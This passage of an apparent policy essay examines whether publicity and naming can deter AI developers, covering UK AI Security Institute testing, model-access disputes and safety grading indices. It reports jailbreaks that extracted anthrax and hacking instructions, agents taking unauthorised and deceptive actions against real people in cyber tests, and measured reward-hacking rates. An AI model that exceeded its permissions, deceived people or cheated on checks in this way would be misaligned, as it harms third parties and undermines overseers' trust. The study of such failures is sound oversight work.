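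*Consumer Product Safety Act, Section 6(b)* (2020), a paper from the law firm Mintz, defends the law by arguing that companies report hazards more readily when they need not fear that the agency will publish inaccurate information. An AI tester that depends on developers for access to unreleased models faces the same trade-off between publicity and cooperation. Peloton's conduct is some evidence against the argument, because confidentiality was available to the company and, by the agency's account, it still waited more than two years to report.

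### Sellers with no reputation to lose

The warning about the Tread+ had nearly every advantage. Peloton was famous, the people at risk lived in its customers' homes, and a short video could show any parent how the injury happened. Peloton imported the machines and sold them through its own showrooms and website, so it could not shift the blame to another company. Owners could also return their treadmills, whereas released copies of an open-weight model cannot be recalled.

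Most of the agency's recent warnings concern sellers very different from Peloton. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Product-safety warnings surged in 2024*, the agency issued two warnings in 2020, 39 in 2023 and 64 in 2024, typically after a company had failed to respond and the agency could not secure a recall. Of the 64 products, 61 were sold online and 42 came from China. The consultant Don Mays counted 422 recalls in 2025 and calculated that there would have been 541 if every company the agency warned about had cooperated, which implies about 119 warnings that year.

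California Insider's *Injuries From Recalled Products Hit Highest Level in 8 Years* quotes the head of the agency describing the manufacturers of illegal Chinese goods as, more often than not, "unreachable, unfindable, or uncooperative". A seller like this may have no brand, no office in the country and no shareholders who read American news, so R in the deterrence inequality is close to zero, and F is too if nobody can collect a fine. Even if every shopper believed the warning, the seller could open another listing under a new name. Consumer Federation of America (2025) reports that sellers do this with products the agency has warned about.

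In one disputed case, the agency warned that a drill could explode and kill its user. *CPSC Is Tough on Chinese Factories* (2026), by the American technology policy think tank ITIF, says the Chinese marketplace Temu still had not removed the drill six months after the warning. Consumer Federation of America says the product on sale was a nearly identical drill from another reseller. If so, Temu may have acted on the warning as written, but shoppers could still buy essentially the same drill.

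Shoppers may not hear about the warnings either. U.S. PIRG Education Fund's *Trouble in Toyland* (2024) says consumers "almost never find out about" them. The growing number of warnings could make this worse, as it did with the car defect notices Gellhorn studied. In one week of May 2025, the agency announced 28 recalls and warnings about Chinese products, according to Foley & Lardner's *CPSC Announces “Record-Breaking Week” of Enforcement Actions Against Chinese Manufacturers*. Probably few of these received as much attention as Peloton's treadmill did.

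U.S. PIRG's review of agency data, reported by ConsumerAffairs, attributed 10 deaths to products that were covered by 2024 warnings and whose makers would not agree to a recall, and 15 to products recalled that year. These counts do not show how many people died after a warning, so they do not measure how often warnings failed. Some warnings do lead to recalls, and Richard Trumka, then an agency commissioner, told California Insider that warnings can be an important way to pressure uncooperative companies.

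The agency has responded partly by turning to companies it can reach. CPSC says it sent online marketplaces more than 88,250 notices to take down recalled or illegal products in 2025, about 50 per cent more than the year before. In 2024 it ordered Amazon to plan how to notify buyers about hazardous products and encourage them to return or destroy the items (Hernandez 2024, NPR). ITIF wants the agency to publish safety figures for each marketplace, so that the blame falls on a company shoppers recognise. The same approach could apply to AI when regulators can't reach a model's maker but a well-known cloud company hosts the model.

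### Food recalls before 2011

The US Food and Drug Administration relied on requests and publicity until January 2011, when the Food Safety Modernization Act gave it the power to order recalls of most foods. Before that, a company that refused a recall request could keep selling contaminated food while the agency prepared a court case. Congress acted after a series of outbreaks, including one in 2008 and 2009 that investigators traced to a single peanut processor, whose ingredients were in thousands of products made by other companies. Shoppers who knew the processor's name still could not tell which of those products to avoid.

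Under the new law, the agency must still give the company a chance to recall the food voluntarily first. If the agency then orders the company to stop distribution, it must offer an informal hearing within two days. This is much faster than the CPSC's formal hearing, so a stop order can include a chance to reply without leaving the public at risk for months.

### Punishment before proof

Peloton never had a hearing on whether its treadmill was defective. The agency published its judgement, the shares fell, and in the settlement Peloton gave up its right to contest the charges. The evidence against the Tread+ was strong, but the same events would have hurt an innocent company. Section 6(b) requires the agency to retract an inaccurate statement as prominently as it made it, but a retraction will not bring back customers who have already bought a rival's treadmill.

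The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) met this objection when it tried to name more of the financial firms it was investigating. It had named them only in exceptional circumstances, but in February 2024 it proposed to name a firm whenever it judged this to be in the public interest. It argued that publicity would deter others and encourage witnesses to come forward. Firms, ministers and a House of Lords committee objected that an investigation proves nothing and that many end without any action. The FCA offered to give firms longer notice, but in March 2025 it dropped the plan for lack of support.

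The firms had reason to worry. Armour, Mayer and Polo measured reputational losses of nearly nine times the fines, but those losses followed proven misconduct. Suppose that half of all investigated firms are guilty, and that investors know this. When the regulator names a firm at the start of an investigation, the firm's market value might then fall by about half as much, or four and a half times the typical fine. An innocent firm would suffer the same loss, and might wait years for the regulator to clear it.

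Silence about a dangerous product also harms people. Peloton kept selling the treadmill, and families kept using it, during the 45 days between the company learning of the child's death and the agency's warning. *Blumenthal Statement on the Recall of Peloton's Tread+ Treadmill* called the recall "dangerously delayed" and accused the company of obstructing both the investigation and the warnings.

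This reply is strongest when the danger is continuing. Naming a bank before the investigation ends protects few people if the bank mis-sold a product five years ago and has since stopped, whereas every week of delay matters when a machine is injuring children now. The FCA's final position partly reflects this difference, since it kept the option of naming unauthorised firms whose activities might still be harming consumers.

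If the public cannot yet use an AI model, giving the developer a short period to reply to the findings would do little harm, provided that the developer also had to wait before releasing the model. Voluntary testing agreements do not require this, so a developer could receive the findings, dispute them, and release the model before the notice period ended.

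## The UK AI Security Institute: testing without power to stop a release

The UK AI Security Institute works under voluntary agreements of this kind. The British government set it up in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. It has about 100 staff, many of them from AI companies, universities and the intelligence services. Its annual budget is about £66 million, according to Mint's *AI oversight*, while its American counterpart, CAISI, gets $10 million. Its researchers test whether frontier models can help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a chemical or biological weapon. They also test whether a determined user can get past a model's safeguards, and how models behave when they act on their own.

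AISI gets models before release because developers choose to share them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has no legal power to demand a model and that only legislation could change this. Developers also do not tell AISI how they train their best models, so it has to judge those models mostly by their behaviour.

AISI also cannot prevent a release. On 13 October 2026 its director, Henry de Zoete, told a House of Commons committee that AISI does not certify, approve or reject models. Infobae's *OpenAI y Anthropic le pidieron al Parlamento británico que los regule* (2026) reports that he also acknowledged AISI could not stop a company from releasing a model that AISI considered dangerous. Cat Little, the most senior official at the Cabinet Office, which oversees AISI, agreed that the whole regime was voluntary for now.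 No other British body can block a release either. ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* reports that, a month earlier, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights had concluded that regulators could neither test AI systems before release nor block those with unacceptable risks.

### From a test to a fix

In spring 2026 the New York Times watched four of AISI's experts try to get a chatbot to give instructions for making anthrax. According to the article, which The Indian Express republished, the chatbot refused direct requests, so the team used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts, and it eventually gave a full answer. The same team had recently broken through the safeguards of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours and obtained hacking tips. Xander Davies, who leads the team, said AISI sends its results to the company, which tries to fix the problem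 and reports back.

The government told Parliament in November 2025 that AISI had tested over 30 models and that its findings led to "tangible changes to AI models before deployment" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release.

Private reporting like this can be useful without publicity. If a fix is easy and doesn't delay the launch, a developer benefits from making it before criminals or journalists find the flaw. But outsiders can't easily check how much the fixes achieve, because the government has described them only in general terms, without saying which models changed or whether AISI thought the changes were enough. The Times reported that AISI had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested, so hardly any frontier model would have reached the public if a major gap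 were enough reason to withhold one.

AISI therefore has no pass mark, which matters for publicity as well as for law. In its warning about Peloton's treadmill, the Consumer Product Safety Commission told parents to stop using the machine. AISI describes what a model can do and how easily its safeguards can be bypassed, and leaves readers to decide whether that is acceptable. In Yadin's terms, this is closer to disclosure than to shaming.

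AISI is in a difficult position when a developer cannot fix a fault before launch or does not consider it serious. It can then keep arguing, alert ministers and the security services, or make the fault public.

### How much becomes public under a company's name

AISI's founding document, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, gave governments a key role in providing "publicly accountable evaluations of AI systems". When the government renamed the institute in 2025, AISI changed a reason its website gave for evaluating models from "public accountability" to keeping the public "safe and secure", according to a Politico report quoted in Transformer's *The AI Security era has begun*. The new wording is weak evidence on its own, but AISI's publications fit it better than the old wording.

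Raconteur reported that 1.8 million attempts to break the safeguards of 22 models produced more than 62,000 harmful behaviours, or about one for every 29 attempts. Every model was vulnerable. AISI did not name the models. At that point it had published detailed evaluations of only two named models, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

A customer who reads that all 22 models failed has no reason to leave one developer for another. The Surgeon General's report on smoking had a similar effect, since it singled out no manufacturer. The effect of anonymous AI results may be even weaker, because a smoker could give up cigarettes, while a business that depends on AI will probably keep using some model. Anonymous results can still help legislators, and companies deciding how much to spend on their own precautions.

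The Times also agreed to withhold the name of the chatbot that gave the anthrax instructions, for safety reasons. This was reasonable, because anyone who wanted such instructions would otherwise learn which product to attack and that an attack could succeed. Security researchers commonly give software makers time to fix a flaw before publishing it for the same reason. AISI's methods are also sensitive. Some of its tests draw on secret knowledge about weapons, and it says on its website that it cannot publish the full scope of its methods and research objectives.

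But the same article named OpenAI as the maker of the chatbot that gave hacking tips. If companies are left unnamed when the information is too dangerous, those with the worst faults are the most likely to stay anonymous. The share price studies suggested that reputational sanctions are weak when the victims are strangers to the company. Withholding the company's name weakens these sanctions further in many of the same cases, such as when a chatbot helps with biological weapons.

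For the hypothetical developer in the first section, the expected loss depends heavily on the share of faults that testers publish under the company's name. If they publish 10 per cent of the faults they find instead of 75 per cent, the probability of exposure falls from 0.3 to 0.04, and the expected loss falls from $300 million to $40 million, a tenth of the gain from releasing early. Better testing would barely change this, since the expected loss would be only $50 million even if the testers never missed a fault.

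AISI could solve part of the problem by withholding a developer's name until the developer had fixed the fault, then publishing the name, the fault and the time the repair took. Developers would know that a bad result would eventually appear under their name. This would not work for a fault that nobody knows how to fix, or for an open-weight model, because old copies stay vulnerable after the developer releases a better version.

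On 7 September 2026 Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, complained to de Zoete that AISI had left a meeting request unconfirmed for almost two months and then proposed a date when members would be away. He wrote that this was not how public institutions should work with Parliament (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). According to Mint, AISI's staff are under strict non-disclosure agreements but talk privately about their worries over new systems.

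### When AISI did name companies

AISI has published prominent findings about named models. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos but kept it from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access, and it released its results six days after the announcement. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* describes them as a warning that Mythos could break into previously secure critical infrastructure. Security experts cited the results widely. But Anthropic had already withheld the model for much the same reason, so AISI was confirming the company's judgement rather than opposing it.

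The August case was less favourable to the companies. Between 25 and 28 July, AISI ran 122 cybersecurity tests in which AI agents had access to the live internet. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that agents took 19 unauthorised actions across ten of the tests. Some of these actions were deceptive and targeted real people and organisations. AISI published an account on 4 August, a week after it discovered the problem, and named both models involved. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried* attributes 17 of the actions to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and the other two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

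Neither company disputed the account. OpenAI confirmed the findings. Anthropic acknowledged the incident in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) and said it was analysing what had happened. It also pointed out that AISI had deliberately given the model internet access and that the model was running without its usual cyber safeguards. In *Alignment assessment cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic said it planned an alignment assessment of the transcripts from AISI's tests, to study whether the model had behaved as its makers intended.

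So AISI will sometimes name a company over bad behaviour, and the company may respond by investigating. But this case was unusual because the incident happened in AISI's own test and involved outsiders, which made it hard to keep quiet, and AISI had to explain its own part. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI found no resulting harm and said the test conditions did not reflect commercial use. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to invited organisations doing defensive security work, so it had few customers to lose. The finding also came too late to affect the release of Mythos 5 and did not prevent Anthropic from launching a successor four weeks later.

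### The access dispute of September and October 2026

Anthropic released that successor, Claude Mythos 5.1, to approved partners on 1 September without any testing by AISI. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which drew on Financial Times reporting, this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release evaluations. De Zoete wrote to MPs that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had the model. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra at about the same time, after AISI had tested it.

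Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, said that an institute that depends on companies volunteering their models "has no teeth". The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* gave the opposing view that withholding one model might be a single decision rather than a policy, and suggested that the next launch would show which.

The next launches came on 22 September, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to give their new models to AISI until American agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, a senior official said the administration wanted to review each model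 and secure American systems before sharing it with partners, and described this as its policy for every new frontier model.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri say access returned after 17 days, counting from Politico's report on 24 September to a Daily Telegraph report on 11 October that Britain had its access back. The interruption may have been longer than that. Counting from the launch of Mythos 5.1, the gap was 40 days. British ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely. The Indian Express reported that Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, said in October that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He was confident that this would continue, but added that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

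Companies that had good relations with AISI and still praised independent testing seem to have put their own government's request first. If AISI had been able to demand the models under British law, the companies would have had to choose between two governments. That might have strengthened AISI's position, but it would not have guaranteed access to a model on American servers.

### Can a tester that depends on goodwill afford to shame?

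One argument holds that AISI can't credibly threaten to condemn a developer in public. Suppose, using invented numbers, that AISI expects to test ten more models from one developer, find a serious fault in eight, and get seven of those fixed in private. Publicly condemning the developer over the eighth may prevent one bad release, but if the developer then refuses to cooperate over the next ten models, AISI loses about seven fixes. A sensible tester would keep quiet, and a developer that understands this has little to fear from ignoring AISI.

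The calculation assumes that all the faults are equally bad. If the one that the developer refuses to fix could help someone start an epidemic, preventing that release matters far more than seven ordinary repairs, and AISI should speak out even if it loses access. Its threat to publish is therefore most believable when the danger is extreme and AISI is sure of its evidence. AISI will usually see more benefit in staying silent about faults that are serious but uncertain, or that build up over many releases, and these are probably much more common than extreme dangers.

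AISI named Anthropic in August and lost its access in September. The timing fits retaliation, but the other evidence suggests a different cause. AISI had named OpenAI in the same report, and OpenAI still submitted GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's explanation covered every organisation outside the United States, and the White House request applied to both companies. Anthropic had publicly acknowledged AISI's report the day before Mythos 5.1 launched, and said that it was analysing the incident.

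Withdrawing from testing also puts a company's reputation at risk. The Financial Times covered Anthropic's decision, and the leader of the Liberal Democrats raised it with the Prime Minister in the Commons, as LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* reports. A company that cut AISI off just after an unfavourable finding would look as if it had something to hide. Developers also benefit from the tests, because experts attack their products before criminals try to, and because they can cite the results. OpenAI's representative cited its collaboration with the American and British governments when defending its safety work to New York City's council in October 2026, according to ABC Color's *Las empresas de IA defienden sus controles de seguridad ante el Concejo* (2026).

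The dispute also weakens the case for silence, because AISI had kept much of its work private for years and still lost access when the White House intervened. Discretion can keep a developer friendly, but it doesn't protect AISI's access when others have a say in the decision.

On this evidence, the claim that AISI cannot risk shaming anyone is too strong. It named two of its most important partners and went on working with both. But it has not publicly told a named developer, in any of these cases, not to release a model the developer wanted to release. Deterrence would depend on the threat of such a statement, and the arguments for staying quiet are strongest in that situation, because the developer would have hundreds of millions of dollars at stake instead of some embarrassment over a test.

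### What OpenAI and Anthropic promised MPs

At the October hearing, MPs asked the companies what they would do if Britain's intelligence agencies (MI5, MI6 and GCHQ) or AISI showed that a model was dangerous. TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI* reports their answers. Tom Duff Gordon of OpenAI said the company would check the warning immediately, as a top priority, and that if it controlled the model, it could pause deployment or training, or decide against release. Liam Booth-Smith of Anthropic said the company would withdraw a model from the market if any of the agencies presented convincing evidence that it was unsafe.

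Anthropic's answer was firmer, since Booth-Smith described what Anthropic would do and Duff Gordon described what OpenAI could do. But both answers depend on the company's judgement. Anthropic would decide whether the evidence was convincing, and a company that stands to lose a large sale is not neutral. Both representatives also warned that they might be unable to switch off a model that another company was running on its own servers.

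LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told* reports that Duff Gordon sought to reassure MPs by telling them OpenAI had scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. At least eight days earlier, the speaker of New York's council, Julie Menin, had asked representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, who were under oath, to commit to holding back any model that failed an internal test or an evaluation by outsiders the company had not chosen. ABC Color reports that OpenAI's representative replied that the company would not release models it did not consider safe. Under that commitment, OpenAI would still make the decision, even if an outside tester disagreed.

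Public assurances give AISI some leverage. If it presented strong evidence and Anthropic released the model anyway, AISI could point to a specific promise made to Parliament, which is easier for the public to judge than a technical dispute about safeguards. But AISI would have to disclose enough of the evidence to show that the promise's condition had been met, and it might consider that too dangerous if the evidence concerned a biological weapon.

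OpenAI and Anthropic told the committee that voluntary commitments were not enough. Booth-Smith wanted mandatory rules, and Duff Gordon wanted some mandatory elements, starting with incident reports. Google DeepMind's representative declined to endorse a binding framework and said the company's priority was to work on standards, while Meta's representative welcomed Britain's existing sector regulators, Infobae reports. Byrne took the disagreement as proof that the country could not rely on self-regulation.

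### The case for a separate regulator

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, praises AISI's expertise but says that it "is not a regulator". The committee argues that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when official and company assessments of safety differ. Its list of ten gaps in British safeguards includes the lack of any power to restrict or halt deployment.

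The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. SCL, a British society for technology law, summarises the division of labour it proposes:

- Ministers, who answer to Parliament, would decide which risks society should accept.
- AISI would supply the technical evidence for those decisions.
- Developers of designated high-risk systems would have to substantiate their safety claims and give independent evaluators meaningful access.
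- A new regulator, separate from AISI, could require outside verification, pause high-risk training and testing, delay or prohibit deployment, and suspend a service whose risks nobody can control.

A significant change in a system's capabilities, safeguards or use would trigger a new assessment.

This would deal with several of AISI's difficulties. A legal right of access would stop developers from retaliating by withholding models. Ministers would have to set the thresholds that AISI's tests now lack. A regulator could also act on evidence too dangerous to publish by showing it privately to the developer and a court, whereas a reputational sanction has no force until the public hears about it. Keeping the regulator separate from AISI would let AISI's researchers continue working with developers while the regulator gave the orders, although developers would surely be more guarded if they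 knew that a test result could lead to a ban.

Secret evidence would make mistakes harder for outsiders to detect, which is one reason for a right of appeal. The committee says companies, the public and Parliament are entitled to know who sets the limits, on what evidence, and how to challenge those limits.

A harder problem is that most of the leading models come from companies based in the United States and China, which the committee describes as beyond Britain's jurisdiction. A British order could keep a model off the British market. The developer might then delay its global launch to avoid losing British customers, or it might launch everywhere else. Neither choice would do much to prevent a cyberattack on Britain by someone using the model abroad. For open-weight models, the order would have to come before release and bind a foreign developer. The committee recognises these limits and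 calls for international cooperation on access, safety assessments and high-risk releases, but it does not want Britain to wait for a treaty before acting at home.

The government has wavered on whether to make testing mandatory. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said the government would make the voluntary testing agreements mandatory, Transformer reported. In April 2026 Narayan told Parliament that regulators should deal with the vast majority of AI systems at the point of use, in an answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). By August, after the incidents in testing, Narayan was defending the voluntary system but would not rule out a law. In a letter to Byrne on 23 September, Narayan (2026) wrote that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

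On 30 November, twelve days after the committee's report, Prime Minister Andy Burnham read MPs part of a letter from AISI. It warned that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. The passages he read concerned the whole industry and named no company. Burnham called for an international agreement under which independent experts could check how developers manage such risks, asked companies to be transparent, and announced a Cabinet committee to oversee the government's work on AI. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* says he is "offering" AISI's expertise to developers for independent evaluation, which they can decline.

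## Safety grades and public charges of broken promises

Developers can turn down AISI's help, but many have made written safety promises that critics try to hold them to in public. The promises cited most often are the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which were accepted at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 by 16 companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, now called Z.ai. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The commitments are voluntary, so private groups police them by grading developers or accusing them of breaking their word.

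### What the companies promised in Seoul

The full text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy held in an archive of AI policy documents. Each company undertook to:

- assess a frontier model's risks before deploying it;
- set thresholds above which a severe risk would be intolerable, and explain how it would stay below them;
- publish these rules in a safety framework by the next summit, held in France in February 2025;
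- report publicly on what its models can do and where they fall short, and explain what part, if any, governments and other outsiders play in assessing the risks.

The companies also promised that, "in the extreme", they would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds, which resembles a stop order that a company issues to itself. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, particularly welcomed the promise, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*.

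The company also sets the threshold and judges whether a model has crossed it. It can withhold information that would increase risk or is too commercially sensitive to publish, and it can change its approach if it publicly explains why. It must report on its models, but the text sets no deadline for doing so after a release. An outsider can therefore show that a document is missing, but can rarely show that a company released a model above its own threshold. The two best-known accusations were about missing documents.

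### How the AI Safety Index works

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, grades developers about twice a year. The stated aim of its *AI Safety Index* (2026) is to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards".

The Summer 2026 edition covers nine companies. The institute's staff collected public documents, test results and news reports up to 3 June, and sent each company a 35-question survey, which five companies answered. They sorted the evidence into 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew best, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The institute converted the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, averaged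 them within each domain, then averaged the six domain scores.

Because the domains count equally, a high grade in one can offset a low grade in another. Anthropic received a B+ for sharing information and a D+ for existential safety, the domain that covers plans for controlling extremely capable systems.

The table gives figures for the last three editions, taken from the Future of Life Institute and the July and December editions of its *AI Safety Index* (2025).

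| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C− (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | D− (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | not graded | D− (0.98) | D− (0.87) |
| xAI | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
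| DeepSeek | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | not graded | not graded | F (0.33) |

Small changes in score mean little. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C when its score dropped by 0.03 points. DeepSeek's score almost tripled and then more than halved, although the reviewers asked it to publish a safety framework in all three editions. The panel and the indicators changed between editions, which probably explains some of these swings.

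### Did practice improve after low grades?

Grades rose most between the first two editions. In the first, in December 2024, Meta got an F, xAI a D−, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a D+, and Anthropic a C, according to the United Nations University's *AI Safety Alert*. All five did better in the second, in July 2025. But the Seoul deadline for safety frameworks fell between the two editions, so the promise to meet it may have contributed more to the improvement than the low grades did.

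Meta's later rise is the best evidence that the index influences companies. In December 2025 the reviewers advised Meta to answer the survey and improve its testing. By the next edition it had answered, published a more detailed framework, and run more internal and external tests. Its gain of 0.22 points is smaller than DeepSeek's swings, but the changes in its practices are real. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the survey was already affecting companies' internal discussions and that their growing participation "shows that they care" (Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026)). Tegmark has an obvious interest in thinking so, and the number of companies answering did not grow between the last two editions, since Meta joined but xAI dropped out.

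xAI went the other way. The December edition credited it with publishing a safety framework. Seven months later the reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team, and nothing in the framework that tied a crossed threshold to a decision about release. They also failed it on current harms, after a scandal over sexualised images made with its chatbot, Grok. A series of low grades had evidently not worried xAI enough to stop its decline.

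Whistleblowing policies are a clearer test because the reviewers made a specific request. In July 2025 only OpenAI had published its policy, and only after press reports about its restrictive non-disparagement clauses. The Future of Life Institute asked four other companies to do the same. By December, the institute reported, Anthropic had promised to publish its policy soon, and by the following summer it had done so. xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not, although the last two had shared some details. One company in four is a modest result, and California's new AI law, which also protects whistleblowers, may have contributed to it.

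Legal deadlines explain the safety frameworks at least as well as the grades do. The institute itself reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller versions as American and European deadlines approached. All five belong to American groups, which California's law can apply to. The four companies without a framework are Mistral, which is French, and three Chinese developers. The reviewers' repeated requests to the Chinese companies produced no frameworks, which suggests that grades alone are not enough. Mistral fits the legal explanation less well because it is based in the European Union, but regulators there could not yet impose fines when the institute finished collecting evidence.

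Mistral and Z.ai had both promised in Seoul to publish a framework. The institute publicly reminded Z.ai of this in July 2025. Nearly a year later, about 16 months after the deadline, neither company had published one.

Some practices also got worse. In July 2025 the reviewers praised Anthropic for running the only trials with human participants to test how much a model could help someone create a biological threat. A year later they found no such trials for any of the nine companies' flagship models.

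### Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it described as experimental, on 25 March 2025 without a system card. Within days anyone could use the model for free. Google published a six-page card on 16 April, 22 days after the release, and a fuller one on 28 April.

On 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, in an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments and that outside testers, including AISI, had examined the model. Time magazine reported that AISI had received the model only after the March release.

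The Seoul commitments set no deadline for a report, so the charge of lateness was formally weaker than it sounded. But they also require an assessment before deployment, and for three weeks nobody outside Google could see the results. Calling the model experimental was a poor excuse when the public was already using it.

By the time of the letter, both versions of the card had been out for four months and Google had made the model generally available, so the letter could affect only later releases. Google published a model card for Gemini 3 Pro when it launched the model that November. The accusation may have helped, but Google had also signed the European Union's code of practice for AI developers in the meantime, which changed its legal position.

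xAI's case followed the same course over one summer. It released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 with no system card, and safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised it publicly within a week. They worked for competitors, but anyone could check whether a card existed. The Future of Life Institute had finished scoring before the release. Its July edition, which came out eight days afterwards, advised xAI to publish its test results in "upcoming model cards". On 20 August, six weeks after the release, xAI published a card for Grok 4 and a revised safety framework. In December the reviewers asked it to allow more testing before its next releases than it had for Grok 4.

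Both companies eventually published the missing document, probably sooner because of public criticism. Neither delayed, withdrew or restricted its model because of the accusation. By the time critics could organise, both companies had already gained most of the benefit of an early release (G in the deterrence inequality).

### Anthropic's weakened pledge to pause

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, had committed the company since 2023 to pause if it lacked the safeguards needed to contain a model's capabilities, whatever its competitors did. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, under which it would consider a pause, depending partly on what its competitors were doing.

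Anthropic's stated reason was that pausing alone could make the world less safe. If a careful developer paused while others continued, the company argued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that stopping would not help anyone. The new version also added outside reviews of the company's risk reports.

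One of the index's reviewers judged that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The panel asked Anthropic to reverse it, and found similar retreats at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, said that companies were now planning to release systems even when doing so was demonstrably unsafe (Future of Life Institute).

Anthropic's argument is strongest if its competitors would ignore a pause, and weaker if some would join it or if governments would treat it as a warning. Conditional pledges also have a problem that no company can fix alone. If every developer will stop only when the others do, one developer's refusal frees all the rest. The institute found the same condition in the calls for restraint that Anthropic and OpenAI made in June 2026. Both supported having the option to slow down or pause, but only if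 well-resourced developers in several countries stopped together on terms outsiders could verify.

The new pledge is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, in which the companies promised not to deploy a model whose risks they couldn't keep below their thresholds and made no exception for competition. Anthropic could cite the clause that lets companies change their approach if they explain why, and it did explain. But that clause covers how a company meets the commitments, and an exception for competitors looks more like a change to the commitment itself.

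The change also makes the company harder to shame. Under the old pledge, critics had to show that a model was too capable for its safeguards and that Anthropic had not paused. Now they must also show that competitors' behaviour did not excuse the failure to pause, which gives readers another reason to doubt the charge. If companies are punished only for breaking promises, they have a reason to promise less, or more vaguely, though there is no evidence that this was Anthropic's motive.

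Anthropic's overall score in the index fell only from 2.67 to 2.66 after the retreat, and its grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ to B− because reviewers thought its framework the most detailed. Meta's framework grade also rose, from D+ to C−, in the edition that criticised the company for weakening its own pledge.

### Grading what models do

A developer cannot improve its score on a test of model behaviour by publishing a better policy. In early December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which compares AI models on 17 such tests. The test that drew the most attention measures "reward hacking", or cheating, in which an AI agent exploits a loophole to pass a check without doing the task.

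iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least across 25 scenarios, in 0.8 per cent of cases. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1 per cent, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9 per cent, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. Gray Swan says the target rate should be very close to zero, because agents have chances to cheat many times a day (TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*). An agent with 100 such chances a day would cheat about once at the lowest of these rates and 63 times at the highest.

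The differences are large enough to matter to a buyer, and this kind of cheating usually harms the customer, who pays for work the agent faked. The share price studies found that reputational losses were largest when a company had harmed its own customers, so a bad cheating rate should hurt a developer more than a bad grade for existential safety. But Gray Swan tests models after their release, and its tracker is too new for anyone to know whether customers will switch.

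### Low marks for everyone

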